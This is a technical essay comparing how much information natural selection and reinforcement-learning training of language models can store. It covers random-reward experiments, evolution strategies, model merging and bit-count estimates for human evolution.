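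*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It finds the clipping bias too small to matter and reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. It argues that random rewards do less harm to a model that is usually right, and are more likely to help it, because the model produces few wrong answers for them to reinforce.

Some of the gain may also reflect an artificially low starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team as the original experiment, reports that a "spurious" prompt raised the same Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that papers claiming better reasoning from reinforcement learning should at least show that the trained model outscores the original model with a good standard prompt.

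*Probe with Participation Trophies* found that random rewards can improve accuracy even on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised test questions cannot be the whole explanation. The experiments used copies of the open model OLMo-2 saved at different points in its training. At the end of general pre-training, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised this by an average of 79.5 percentage points, and random rewards by 4.3. After a little further training on selected data, the model started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, though four of the eight runs accounted for most of that gain. In later copies, the average effect of random rewards varied widely and was sometimes negative.

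The researchers then trained the earlier and later copies on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later copy had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier copy gained 2.9. Since the data were identical, the difference must come from the models. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens. One run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

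That 68.5% was the best of 32 runs, and identifying the best run requires an answer key. Keeping the most accurate of 32 random runs is best-of-32 selection on whole models, which can supply up to 5 bits. The average over all runs is therefore the fairer baseline. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards added only 7.7 points beyond what random rewards achieved, about a quarter of the total gain. For OLMo-2 at the end of pre-training, they added 75 points, or 95% of the gain. An improvement in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how much information came from the reward unless the effect of random rewards on the same model is also known.

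### From capacity to information

Morris and colleagues trained 13 parameters of 16 bits each, so the trained weights can hold at most 208 bits about which answers pass. The training run on difficult problems had about 205,000 episodes, and each pass/fail verdict could have supplied up to one bit. If the verdicts supplied anything near 205,000 bits, the weights stored almost none of that information, yet average accuracy rose by 10 points.

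This is a limit only on what the weights had to hold for that particular gain. Full training of a model with billions of weights may store far more from the same rewards, whether or not the extra information improves the model's scores.

A parameter count also doesn't translate directly into bits. Networks can store 2 bits per parameter in long training, and at that rate 13 parameters would hold 26 bits, an eighth of their size in memory. But precision seems to matter when there are few parameters. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, Morris and colleagues got better results from 32-bit numbers than from 16-bit ones, even when the updates took up the same total memory.

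A 208-bit update could also store more than 208 bits of information in Hledík's sense, if coin-toss training almost never produced its values. Similarly, a rare allele can store more than one bit at a site with only two possible states.

Training thirteen parameters can improve mathematical reasoning only because the model's 7.6 billion frozen weights already determine what each of those parameters does. A small update can turn on an ability that the model learned from an enormous amount of text, much as changing one gene could restore the eyes of Worden's moles. Training the same number of parameters improves Llama much less than it improves Qwen, so the size of an update does not determine its effect on its own.

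Tiny adapters could make stored information easier to measure directly. An adapter with 13 parameters, unlike a model with billions of weights, is small enough for a researcher to train repeatedly with correct rewards and with coin-toss rewards, then compare the distributions of the parameter values.

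## Does parallel training have a counterpart to recombination?

In MacKay's model, a population with sex gains thousands of correct sites per generation because recombination puts favourable alleles from different individuals into the same genome. Without sex, those alleles stay in separate lineages, and all but one of the lineages eventually die out, along with their favourable alleles. According to *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?*, this loss matters more than any interaction between genes when selection acts on many sites, because different favourable mutations almost always arise in different individuals.

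A training run also carries out many trials at once. A method that copies the best one and discards the others behaves like an asexual population. Some methods instead combine something from every trial.

### Copying the best and averaging them all

The following example is an illustration for this comparison, not a result from the literature. Suppose a model has *d* parameters, and its score rises steadily in one direction and stays the same in all perpendicular directions. A program makes *N* copies and adds independent Gaussian noise to every parameter of each copy. Let ε*ᵢ* be the perturbation of copy *i*, scaled so that each component has a standard deviation of 1, and let *sᵢ* be the resulting change in score, also in standard deviations. Each perturbation has a length of about √*d*, but its component in the improving direction is only *sᵢ*.

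If the program copies the best of the *N*, the gain is about √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations. For *N* = 1,024, this approximation gives 3.7, and the exact figure is 3.2.

The program could instead add up all the perturbations, each multiplied by its score. In the improving direction, copy *i* contributes *sᵢ*², which is 1 on average, so the total is about *N*. In every other direction the contributions have random signs and largely cancel, leaving about √*N* per direction, or √(*dN*) over all of them. The sum therefore has a length of about √(*N*² + *dN*). Shrinking it to the length of a single perturbation, √*d*, gives a gain of

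$$\sqrt{d}\cdot\frac{N}{\sqrt{N^2+dN}} = \sqrt{\frac{dN}{N+d}}.$$

| Copies *N* | Copy the best | Weighted average, *d* = 1,000 | Weighted average, *d* = 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 3.2 | 22 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 32 | 1,000 |

The average gains close to √*N* while *N* is much smaller than *d*, and levels off at √*d*. It gains much more than copying the best does because it uses far more information. Copying the best uses only the identity of the winner, which is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. Even if the only information kept about each copy were whether it scored above the median, the 1,024 results would supply up to 1,024 bits, and an average weighted by +1 and −1 would gain 26 standard deviations. Under the earlier limit, a shift of *D* nats can gain at most √(2*D*) standard deviations, which is 3.7 for 10 bits and 38 for 1,024 bits.

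In *Genetic repair* (Beyer, 2002), Hans-Georg Beyer uses the title term for this cancelling. He describes recombination as a way to extract what the selected individuals have in common, since that is probably what made them fit. Averaging also dilutes the defects that each carries separately.

### The √*d* ceiling and MacKay's √*G*

MacKay's √*G* is a number of sites gained per generation, whereas √*d* is a number of standard deviations, so comparing them requires a common unit. When half of the sites are correct, scores in MacKay's population have a standard deviation of √*G*/2 sites. A perfect genome has *G*/2 more correct sites than the average, so it is √*G* standard deviations above the average. In standard deviations, the ceilings are therefore the same, √*G* for a genome with every site correct and √*d* for a step entirely in the improving direction.

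MacKay's population moves toward its ceiling by less than one standard deviation per generation, whereas the weighted average almost reaches its ceiling in one round when *N* is much larger than *d*. The program acts as a global observer because it has the exact value of every perturbation and can combine them all in one calculation, which no fly or human can do.

For the same number of trials, breeding comes close to the gain from a weighted average of perturbations, though it takes longer. For a trait that depends on very many sites, the maximum total response to selection grows with the square root of the number of animals reared. In theory, breeding 10,000 animals gains 57 standard deviations, or 88 if the breeder starts with a larger population and shrinks it over time. A weighted average of 10,000 perturbations gains 100.

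All these figures depend on the assumption that effects add. Suppose instead that the score is the product of two parameters that both start at zero. The perturbations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each score 1, but their average, (0, 0), scores 0. Recombination breaks up MacKay's interacting pairs in the same way.

Unlike evolution, a programmer can remedy this by making the perturbations smaller, because any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average update approaches the ordinary gradient if the size of the noise shrinks faster than 1/√*d* as the number of parameters *d* grows. If the noise shrinks exactly as 1/√*d*, some interactions between parameters still affect the update, and if it shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit. Smaller perturbations cause a problem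 when the reward is pass or fail, because two almost identical models usually pass and fail the same questions. Their scores then tie, so comparing them provides no learning signal.

### Evolution strategies on language models

The weighted average is the core of evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1970s that train by random perturbation. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied one to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each round, the program makes 30 randomly perturbed copies of the model and scores their answers. The copies always output the most probable token, so differences in score come from the weights. The program then moves the original model by the average of the 30 perturbations, weighted by normalised score, and discards the copies.

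They tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model uses basic arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. Every method used the same number of scored answers.

| Model | Untrained | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
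| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The evolution strategy gained an average of 36 percentage points across seven models, compared with 21 for GRPO. This is good evidence that averaging perturbations can work in billions of dimensions, but it comes from a single kind of puzzle. Sarkar and colleagues found that their own evolution strategy performed about as well as GRPO for Qwen models on GSM8K and other mathematics problems.

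Sarkar and colleagues wanted much larger populations, but storing and running a million separately perturbed copies of a model is impractical. Their method, EGGROLL, therefore perturbs each weight matrix by the product of two thin random matrices, as in a low-rank adapter. A rank-1 perturbation can change a matrix in only a very restricted way, but the average of many can have full rank. The update can therefore make changes that no individual copy contained, which is perhaps the most literal counterpart to recombination in machine learning.

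The restriction barely reduces accuracy. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that for a matrix 4,096 wide, rank-1 perturbations add only 0.098% to the sampling variance under a locally linear model. They also replaced EGGROLL's two evaluations per random direction with one. Across 14 training settings with models of up to 14 billion parameters, this change significantly improved performance in 11 and did not significantly reduce it in any.

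To test the effect of population size, Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch with populations ranging from 2 to 1,048,576, using the same amount of text in each round. A population of 2 did much worse than the larger ones. With large populations, the model predicted text better than a transformer of similar dimensions trained by ordinary gradient descent (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58). However, the largest population used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer, and the two models had different designs. The experiment shows that larger populations help, but not that the gain follows a square root.

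They also trained a 14-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model on difficult mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 30% on the AIME 2024 competition problems and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 problems. GRPO needed too much memory to run at that size, so there is no direct comparison.

### Parallel trials and successive trials

Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, prove that the variance of the average falls as 1/*N*, so its noise falls as 1/√*N*, which is the square-root gain. But they show that *N* cancels out if the total number of trials is fixed and the learning rate is proportional to *N*. One round with 100 perturbations then moves the weights as far on average as 100 rounds with one perturbation each, with the same noise. The proof assumes a smooth reward and a region small enough for the gradient to stay constant.

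The advantage of averaging is therefore that trials can run at the same time, since it extracts no more information from each trial than a sequence of small updates would. Successive updates to a single model also accumulate partial successes, because each one adds to the same weights. A biological population needs recombination to do this because its trials take place in separate bodies.

The benefit of averaging over copying is even larger when movement in the wrong direction does harm. Suppose the score falls with the square of the distance from the best possible weights. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between a step and the direct route to those weights, a step of the best length closes a fraction ρ² of the gap in score. For the weighted average,

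$$\rho^2 = \frac{N}{N+d}.$$

In a very large model, combining 1,024 trials in this way achieves nearly as much as 1,024 successive trials, while copying the best of the 1,024 achieves only as much as about ten successive trials.

### Why thirty perturbations can be enough

Under the same formula, the results of Qiu and colleagues look impossible. With *N* = 30 and *d* = 7.6 billion, each round would close four billionths of the gap, and closing half of it would take about 180 million rounds. Earlier evolution strategies used populations of 10,000 or more for far smaller models. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) says the population of 30 overturns a long-held assumption that the method needs thousands.

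The calculation assumes that the score is equally sensitive to all 7.6 billion directions. If only 1,000 directions affect it, *d* becomes 1,000. Each round then closes 3% of the gap, and half the gap is closed after 24 rounds. Nearly all of the update is still random movement, but most of that movement doesn't affect the score.

Qiu and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind, citing *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020). That paper found that training a few parameters that jointly control all the weights can be as effective as training each weight separately. The 13-parameter adapters of Morris and colleagues are a more extreme case. These experiments show that a few directions are enough for improvement, but not that movement in the remaining directions is harmless, which a small population also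 needs.

Some evidence supports that claim too. *CurvZO* (2026) perturbs only selected weights, concentrating on a tiny subset because the score's sensitivity varies so much from weight to weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give shorter answers. Despite random movement in billions of directions, the model trained with the evolution strategy reached a reward of 0.89 at a KL divergence of 0.27 from the original. A GRPO run with a similar reward, 0.88, changed the model's outputs more, with a KL divergence of 1.38, even though its training included a penalty for divergence.

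Another explanation, from *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026), is that large pre-trained models have many better models close by. Gan and Isola randomly perturbed Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that the share of perturbations that improved accuracy rose with model size. On some tasks, keeping the best of 5,000 perturbations worked reasonably well. Copying the best is a poor method in the linear example, but it may be good enough when improvements are this common. In a toy experiment with curves instead of text, useful perturbations were common only after pre-training on a variety of curves. Pre-training also seems to matter in Sarkar and colleagues' experiment, where a population of 2 did badly when training a model from scratch.

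The population can be smaller still. Cho and Han scored each perturbation by adding it to the weights, subtracting it from them, and comparing the two results. With a pass-or-fail reward and two such pairs per round, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved steadily on GSM8K to about 55%. The same run collapsed with the usual normalisation. If one perturbation improves the score by 0.3 and the other by 0.2, normalisation gives them weights of +1 and −1, so the update moves away from the second even though it helped. Some of the apparent need for large populations may therefore come from the normalisation.

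Ties limit how small the population can be. When Cho and Han scored the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 16 questions, the two members of a pair tied 19% of the time. With two pairs, both would tie in about 4% of rounds, and the model would learn nothing from those rounds. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with two pairs and no normalisation avoided collapse on GSM8K but did not improve.

A population of 30 also usually involves far more than 30 evaluations per round, because each perturbed model answers many questions. Sarkar and colleagues estimate that earlier work on reasoning collected hundreds of answers per perturbation, so 30 perturbations would produce thousands of scored answers per round.

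### Averaging over a batch of episodes

Policy gradient training also averages the changes that many trials propose, but the randomness is in the choice of tokens instead of the weights.

Suppose a problem has two independent steps, and a model gets each right 10% of the time. In 20 attempts, it will get the first step right about twice and the second about twice, but there is an 82% chance that it will never get both right in the same attempt. If the grader awards half a point for each correct step, the update makes both correct steps more likely, and the model can then produce a solution that no earlier attempt contained. Copying the best attempt would usually preserve only one correct step.

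With ten such steps, one attempt in ten gets any given step right, but only one in ten billion would get all ten right. *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012) points out that recombination can speed up such a search exponentially if the parts can be improved independently. The speedup also depends on how the parts are encoded, because many combinations may not work at all.

A pass-or-fail reward removes much of this benefit. If the grader accepts only solutions with both steps right, 82% of the batches of 20 contain no success, and GRPO makes no update from them. Training can combine partial successes from different attempts only if a partial success raises the reward, either directly or by making a pass more likely.

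The noise in an average of *B* independent episodes falls as 1/√*B*, but attempts at the same question are rarely independent. If the noise in any two of 32 proposed changes has a correlation of 0.1, their average is only as reliable as that of about 8 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of attempts can make the average more reliable than that of 10 independent ones.

In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, increasing GRPO's group size from 8 to 30 attempts raised the average gain only from 21.3 to 21.4 points. This does not contradict the square-root relationship, because the total number of scored answers was the same, so larger groups left fewer answers for other questions or later updates.

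### Merging separately trained models

Models trained separately can also be combined, most simply by averaging their weights. If *M* models start from the same weights and train on the same task, each ends up with a shared improvement plus some noise of its own. Averaging keeps the improvement and reduces the noise by a factor of √*M*, provided that the noise is independent and effects add. This gain is predicted from the additive model rather than measured in merged models. It would also be modest, since averaging four models would only halve the noise.

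Merging specialists is closer to what sex does, because the specialists have learned different things. But averaging four specialists applies only a quarter of each one's changes. Adding their changes in full avoids this, but exposes each skill to side effects from the other three, which can be serious. Gan and Isola found that the perturbations that most improved one task tended to make others worse, and that this specialisation increased with model size.

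Another difficulty is that two networks can do the same thing with different weights. Suppose a network has two internal units, one that responds to cats and one that responds to dogs. A second network works equally well with the two units swapped. If a programmer averages the two networks' weights position by position, both units in the merged network respond equally to cats and dogs, so it cannot tell a cat from a dog. In biology, the two parents' copies of a gene normally occupy the same place on the chromosome, so recombination exchanges one copy of a gene for another copy of the same gene. Models that start from the same pre-trained weights are more likely to have kept their units in matching positions, but long separate training can undo the match.

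Evolutionary merging uses selection to look for combinations of models that work. Qiu and colleagues cite two examples, one by Akiba and colleagues and one by Du and colleagues. The first, *Evolutionary optimization of model merging recipes*, applies selection to the recipe for combining existing models. Merging recombines the models, so the search only has to adjust the recipe, which has far fewer numbers than the models have weights.

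Gan and Isola avoided the problem of incompatible weights by keeping the best 50 of 5,000 perturbed models and taking a majority vote on their answers. With the same training computation, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and an evolution strategy on models of up to 8 billion parameters, although part of the gain came from better formatting of answers. Running all 50 models takes 50 times as much computation as running one, unless further training transfers the group's answers to a single model.

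The benefit of voting also depends on independent errors. If 51 models each choose the right one of two answers 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single model.

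## The two rates on one scale

We can compare the rates of natural selection and reinforcement learning by treating each episode as an individual and each update as a generation. Batch size, the number of episodes used for each update, then corresponds to population size. Thinking Machines report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates, each based on 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 episodes. In these terms, its training resembles 10,400 generations of a population of 512.

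The two familiar figures, one bit per generation and one bit per episode, cover different numbers of trials. An episode is a single trial, whereas a generation is a round of 512 trials in a population of 512. Comparing the figures directly hides this difference and makes the two processes look equally fast. Multiplying the episode figure alone by 512 would not make them comparable, because the bit per generation measures a shift in a distribution and the bit per episode measures the information in a verdict.

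Suppose half of 512 animals fail to breed and half of a model's 512 answers fail. In both cases, keeping only the successes shifts the distribution by 1 bit, and a list of which trials succeeded contains roughly 512 bits. Goetz illustrates the distinction with questions put to God. If someone divides a population arbitrarily into two groups and asks which is fitter on average, the answer contains 1 bit, but if God sorts *n* organisms into a fitter half and a less fit half, the answer contains about *n* bits.

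The comparison also depends on what counts as a trial. A death is a pass-or-fail judgement, although Ackley (1992) ranks natural selection below reinforcement learning on the grounds that reinforcement supplies judgements of right or wrong and selection supplies "only birth and death". An animal that learns during its life may receive thousands of judgements before it dies, whereas a language model that gets one at the end of a long answer is in much the same position as the genome, which gets one per lifetime.

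### Bits per game

In *Investigating Learning Rates for Evolution and Temporal Difference Learning*, Lucas put both processes on one scale and tested the result. He invented a board game in which half the squares hold treasure. Two players take turns occupying squares until the board is full, and the player with more treasure wins. Players learn only whether they won, lost or drew, but the treasure stays in the same places from game to game, so they can gradually work out where it is. Lucas counts the treasure's layout as 64 bits of information for a board of 64 squares.

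The evolutionary method keeps the winner of a league of *n* players, which supplies at most log₂ *n* bits of information. Each player meets every other twice, so a league takes *n*(*n* − 1) games. The reinforcement-learning method adjusts a single player after every game. Each game has three possible results, so it supplies at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

| Method | Limit per game | Games needed at that limit | Games actually needed |
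|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution, league of 2 | 0.5 bits | 128 | 724 |
| Evolution, league of 5 | 0.12 bits | 533 | 2,188 |
| Evolution, league of 10 | 0.037 bits | 1,729 | 5,223 |
| Reinforcement learning, final result only | 1.6 bits | 40 | 170 |

The limits rank the methods correctly by speed, though each method needed three to six times as many games as its limit implies. Evolution with a league of ten was about 30 times slower than reinforcement learning, largely because it discarded so much information. The league played 90 games, but the method used only the identity of the overall winner, which provides 3.3 bits. A full ranking of the ten players would have provided up to 22 bits.

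Lucas also let the reinforcement learner adjust its estimates during the game by comparing each position with the next. By his formula, this raises the limit to 298 bits per game, enough to learn the whole board in a fraction of one game, but the learner still needed 107 games. Nearly all the extra bits recorded which moves the players had made, and those moves gave little information about where the treasure was.

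### The rates side by side

In the table below, a ceiling is an upper limit that the process may fall far short of. An estimated ceiling is one calculated from inputs that are partly guesses or come from one experiment. A model result is what a particular model achieves.

| Process | Trials per round | Bits per trial | Bits per round | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asexual population of 512; the better half breeds | 512 | 1 | 512 | Ceiling |
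| Human-like population, *C* = 0.03 | 10,000 | 0.06 | 600 | Estimated ceiling |
| MacKay's sexual population, 10⁸ sites | About 7 million | 0.0006 | 4,000 on average | Model result |
| Update from 512 episodes, pass rate 0.5 | 512 | 1 | 512 | Ceiling |
| Update from 512 episodes, pass rate 0.01 | 512 | 0.08 | 41 | Ceiling |
| Update from 512 episodes, pass rates as in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* | 512 | 0.4 | About 200 | Estimated ceiling |

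The human-like population and the update at a pass rate of 0.5 have similar ceilings per round, but only because the population completes about 20 times as many trials. Per trial, the update's ceiling is 17 times higher. At a pass rate of 0.01, the ceilings per trial are nearly equal.

The 10,000 is an effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would undergo as much genetic drift as the real one. Real populations usually contain more individuals than this, so the ceiling per actual individual is probably below 0.06 bits.

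The 4,000 bits in MacKay's model are the average stored by each genome per generation, so they are not directly comparable with the ceilings. The row assumes 3.4 million parents, enough to avoid losing correct alleles, and twice as many young. Half of the young survive to breed, so the ceiling is 1 bit per young animal, or about 6.8 million bits per generation, roughly 1,700 times what each genome stores.

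*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* objects that nobody sees species gaining thousands of bits per generation, and that a gain of about one bit fits the observed pace of evolution. This is a reason to doubt that real species come near MacKay's rate, but it is a weak test because information spread thinly over many sites would be hard to see in fossils or living animals.

### Do the ceilings limit the same thing?

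The ceiling for selection and the entropy of a reward are both 1 bit per trial when half of the trials succeed, but they differ when success is rarer.

Suppose that only the best 1% of an asexual population breeds, and that 1% of a model's answers pass. Each verdict on an answer carries 0.08 bits. Selection raises the chance that an offspring's parent is in the top 1% from 1 in 100 to certainty, so each birth adds log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, to the ceiling. But a list of who bred contains only 0.08 bits per individual, the same as a verdict. The ceiling is higher because each individual that breeds has about 100 offspring, and the calculation counts each offspring as a separate improbable event.

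The cause is a difference in baselines. In biology, "without selection" usually means that every individual has the same chance of becoming a parent at each birth. The baseline for reinforcement learning was random grading with the same pass rate as real grading, which keeps the number of successes and removes only their connection with correctness. The biological equivalent would let a random 1% of the population breed. Against that baseline, the ceiling for selection also falls to about 0.08 bits per individual.

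With matching baselines, the two rates can be compared directly. Both limit how far the final genomes or weights can differ from what uninformative results would have produced. The choice of baseline hardly matters for the human-like population, because selection is weak and chance accounts for most of the variation in offspring numbers.

Reward entropy also limits how much one can learn from the trained weights about an answer key that was unknown beforehand. The KL divergence between training on real rewards and training on random ones does not depend on what anyone knew. Even if everyone already had the key and could learn nothing new about it from the weights, real rewards would still change the weights differently from random ones.

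Either process can end up storing far less information than its ceiling allows. Suppose that half of a population of 100 carries allele A, each individual has one genome copy, and only carriers of A breed. After one generation, everyone carries A. Without selection, the probability of this would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so the population has reached the ceiling of 100 bits from the no-selection baseline. But even without selection, drift would eventually fix one allele or the other, with a 1 in 2 chance of fixing A, so the distance later shrinks to 1 bit. Hledík and colleagues found a milder version of this in calculations with weaker selection, where the information rose as A spread and then partly disappeared.

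Reinforcement learning could lose information in the same way. If a model is undecided between 56 and 54, a batch of 512 attempts can provide at most 512 bits. But if training with coin tosses as rewards would eventually make the model settle on one of the two answers at random, a model that always gives the right one has stored only 1 bit in its answers.

The two processes also optimise similar quantities. Hledík and colleagues note that, under some assumptions, evolution maximises the average logarithm of fitness while keeping stored information low. Developers often train a model to maximise reward minus a penalty on its KL divergence from the original model. However, this penalty applies to the outputs of a single model, while stored information is calculated by comparing many replays of evolution.

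### Measuring what a training run stores

To measure stored information, a researcher would train a model many times on real rewards and many times on random rewards, then compare the final weights. The comparison is misleading if the random rewards don't match the model's pass rate. Suppose the model never passes and the researcher assigns random rewards by flipping a fair coin. Real rewards leave the weights unchanged because every attempt in a group fails, but the coin flips change them differently in each run. The two sets of weights differ greatly, even though the model has learned nothing about the task.

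The number of runs needed is a harder problem. If all the models trained on real rewards show some behaviour and none of 1,000 models trained on random rewards does, the researcher can conclude that random rewards produce it in roughly 1 in 1,000 runs or fewer, which demonstrates about 10 bits of stored information. Demonstrating 100 bits by counting alone would take about 2¹⁰⁰ random runs.

To go further, the researcher has to assume a shape for the distribution. Suppose accuracy follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, centred on 45% after random training and 75% after real training. The averages are then six standard deviations apart, or 26 bits. This figure depends on whether the bell curve still holds six standard deviations from its centre, where the researcher has no data. Hledík and colleagues could report 88 bits for their simulated population because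 they knew the baseline exactly. Without selection, each of the population's 1,000 sites was equally likely to hold either allele.

Biologists can't rerun human evolution, but they can sometimes measure how often random DNA produces a trait. Hledík and colleagues cite experiments on yeast and bacteria that used random DNA sequences as promoters, which help control how active a gene is. If a cell needs a level of activity that only one random promoter in a million produces, selection has stored about 20 bits by reaching that level. One of the yeast experiments used 100 million random promoters, enough to detect up to about 27 bits for a single trait.

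### Differences that remain

In a population, each trial usually tests a different genome. In ordinary reinforcement learning, all the episodes in a batch come from the same weights and differ only in which tokens the model sampled. Mutations occur regardless of what has worked before, whereas a model's attempts draw on everything it learned in earlier training, so it can pass half the time on problems that random text would almost never solve. Both sources of variation become less informative near the optimum. Lucas points out that most random mutations are then harmful, which makes the winner easier to predict. The results of a model that nearly always passes are also easy to predict, but its developers can switch to harder questions.

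Selection stores the most information per unit of cost when chance dominates each generation. In a population of 10,000 genome copies, an allele at a frequency of 50% with an advantage of 0.01% gains 0.0025 percentage points per generation from selection. Drift typically moves it by 0.5 points, 200 times as much. Selection succeeds only in aggregate, over many generations and sites. Reinforcement-learning updates are also noisy, but developers can reduce the noise by taking smaller steps or using larger batches. A wild population can reduce drift only by having a larger effective size.

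Genomes also decay without selection. At one copying error per 10⁸ letters, a genome copy of three billion letters picks up about 30 new mutations per generation. Part of the selection in each generation therefore goes to removing harmful mutations, which the 600-bit figure does not account for. A model's weights do not change in storage, but further training can overwrite an old ability, so developers may have to keep training the model on that ability to preserve it.

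The rounds also take different amounts of time. With a human generation of 25 years, 600 bits per generation is 24 bits per year. The time an update takes depends on the length of the answers, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (Beren, 2026, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*). At 100 tokens per second, an answer of 200,000 tokens takes 33 minutes. If all 512 attempts run in parallel, an update with a ceiling of 512 bits could take less than an hour. Natural selection can also be fast, since some bacteria can divide every 20 minutes.

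## Human evolution and a large reinforcement-learning run in total bits

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly 7 million years ago. At 25 years per generation, the human line has since gone through about 280,000 generations. Both inputs are uncertain. A split 6 million years ago with 30-year generations gives 200,000, while a split 8 million years ago with 20-year generations gives 400,000. The totals below are proportional to this count, but the choice of limit affects them far more.

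| Limit | Bits per generation | Total over 280,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane: one substitution per 300 generations | 0.05 | 13,000 bits (930 substitutions) |
| Kimura | 0.29 | 81,000 bits |
| Ewens: one substitution per 24 generations | 0.6 | 170,000 bits (11,700 substitutions) |
| One bit per generation | 1 | 280,000 bits |
| Hledík and colleagues: population of 10,000 | 600 | 168 million bits |

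In the two rows that count substitutions, each substitution contributes 14.3 bits. This is the value for a mutation that starts as a single copy in a population of 10,000 people, who carry 20,000 copies of the genome between them.

The first four totals would fit in files of 2 to 35 kilobytes. The last would take 21 megabytes, about 3% of what the human genome could hold. That last total may be too high even as an upper bound. Hledík and colleagues pair a cost of selection of 0.03 bits with a variance in relative fitness of 0.018, but their own formula for small fitness differences gives only 0.013 bits for that variance, which would lower the total to 73 million bits.

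Adaptation would be faster still in MacKay's model, with a genome of 10⁸ sites becoming fully correct in 625,000 years. But the model requires a population of several million, and the human population was probably far smaller for most of its history.

### What the two genomes show

Geneticists first compared the full human and chimpanzee genomes in 2005 and counted about 35 million differences in single DNA letters. If half of these arose on the human side, then under Haldane's limit, selection could account for only one in 19,000 of those 17.5 million changes.

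Drift can account for a large part of the rest. With about 30 new mutations per genome copy, a population of 10,000 people (20,000 genome copies) produces 600,000 mutations per generation. Drift alone fixes one in 20,000 of them, or 30 per generation. Over 280,000 generations this comes to 8.4 million changes, about half the observed number. An earlier split, a higher past mutation rate or variation already present in the shared ancestors could explain the remainder. The number of differences is therefore poor evidence of how much adaptation took place.

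A better guide is the share of changes that selection fixed and the information each one stores. The value of 14.3 bits assumes that selection makes fixation certain. But a new mutation with a 1% advantage is still lost about 98% of the time, and the formula of Hledík and colleagues then gives about 7 bits for each mutation that becomes fixed. The table uses both values.

| Share of human-side changes fixed by selection | Number of changes | Stored information |
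|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17,500 | 0.13–0.25 million bits |
| 1% | 175,000 | 1.3–2.5 million bits |
| 10% | 1.75 million | 13–25 million bits |

Changes in proteins alone could account for only the smaller totals in this table. A typical human protein differs from its chimpanzee counterpart by only two amino acids, about one change in each lineage. With roughly 20,000 proteins, that makes about 20,000 changes in the human lineage. Even if selection fixed every one of them, they would store 140,000 to 290,000 bits, which is about what the limit of one bit per generation allows. If selection fixed a tenth of them, that would be 2,000 changes, still about twice Haldane's 930. The number of adaptive protein changes could therefore easily exceed Haldane's limit, but protein changes alone can't show whether human evolution exceeded one bit per generation. That depends on changes in the DNA that controls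 when and where genes are active, and it is much harder to tell which of those were adaptive.

Counting fixed changes also misses polygenic selection, which acts on traits that depend on many sites. Selection can make a population taller by slightly raising the frequency of thousands of alleles without fixing any of them. In principle, a population could come closest to the ceiling of 168 million bits this way, because a given amount of selection stores the most information when it is spread weakly across many sites.

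However, selection accumulates information slowly. When Hledík and colleagues switched selection on in a simulated population that had evolved without it, information accumulated over about 1/μ generations, where μ is the mutation rate per site. At a rate of 10⁻⁸, this would take 100 million generations, about 360 times as long as the human line has existed. Few sites have had a useful mutation since the human line began, so selection must have worked mostly with alleles that already varied in the ancestral population and the limited number that arose later. The true total is probably far below the ceiling, though nobody can yet say how far.

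### Worden on the human brain

Worden used his speed limit to argue that human brains contain very little design information that other primates' brains lack. He starts 540 million years ago, when trilobites had eyes with thousands of receptors, which would have been useless without a brain to process what they detected. He estimates that animals have gone through 100 million generations since then and gained at most about one bit in each. If a tenth of those bits went to the nervous system, it gained at most about 10 million, which he takes as an approximate upper limit on the design information in any animal brain.

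The human brain has been expanding rapidly for only about 2 million years. Worden concludes that at most a few percent of its design is new, and that humans share about 99% of their brain design with other primates. In his view, the brain grew mainly by adding more of the same circuits.

His paper counts 2 million years as 10,000 generations, which would make each generation 200 years long. At 25 years per generation, there were 80,000 generations. A tenth of a bit per generation comes to 8,000 bits, or 0.08% of the 10 million. Even if the brain had gained three bits per generation, the new design would amount to 240,000 bits, or 2.4%. The error therefore does not affect his conclusion.

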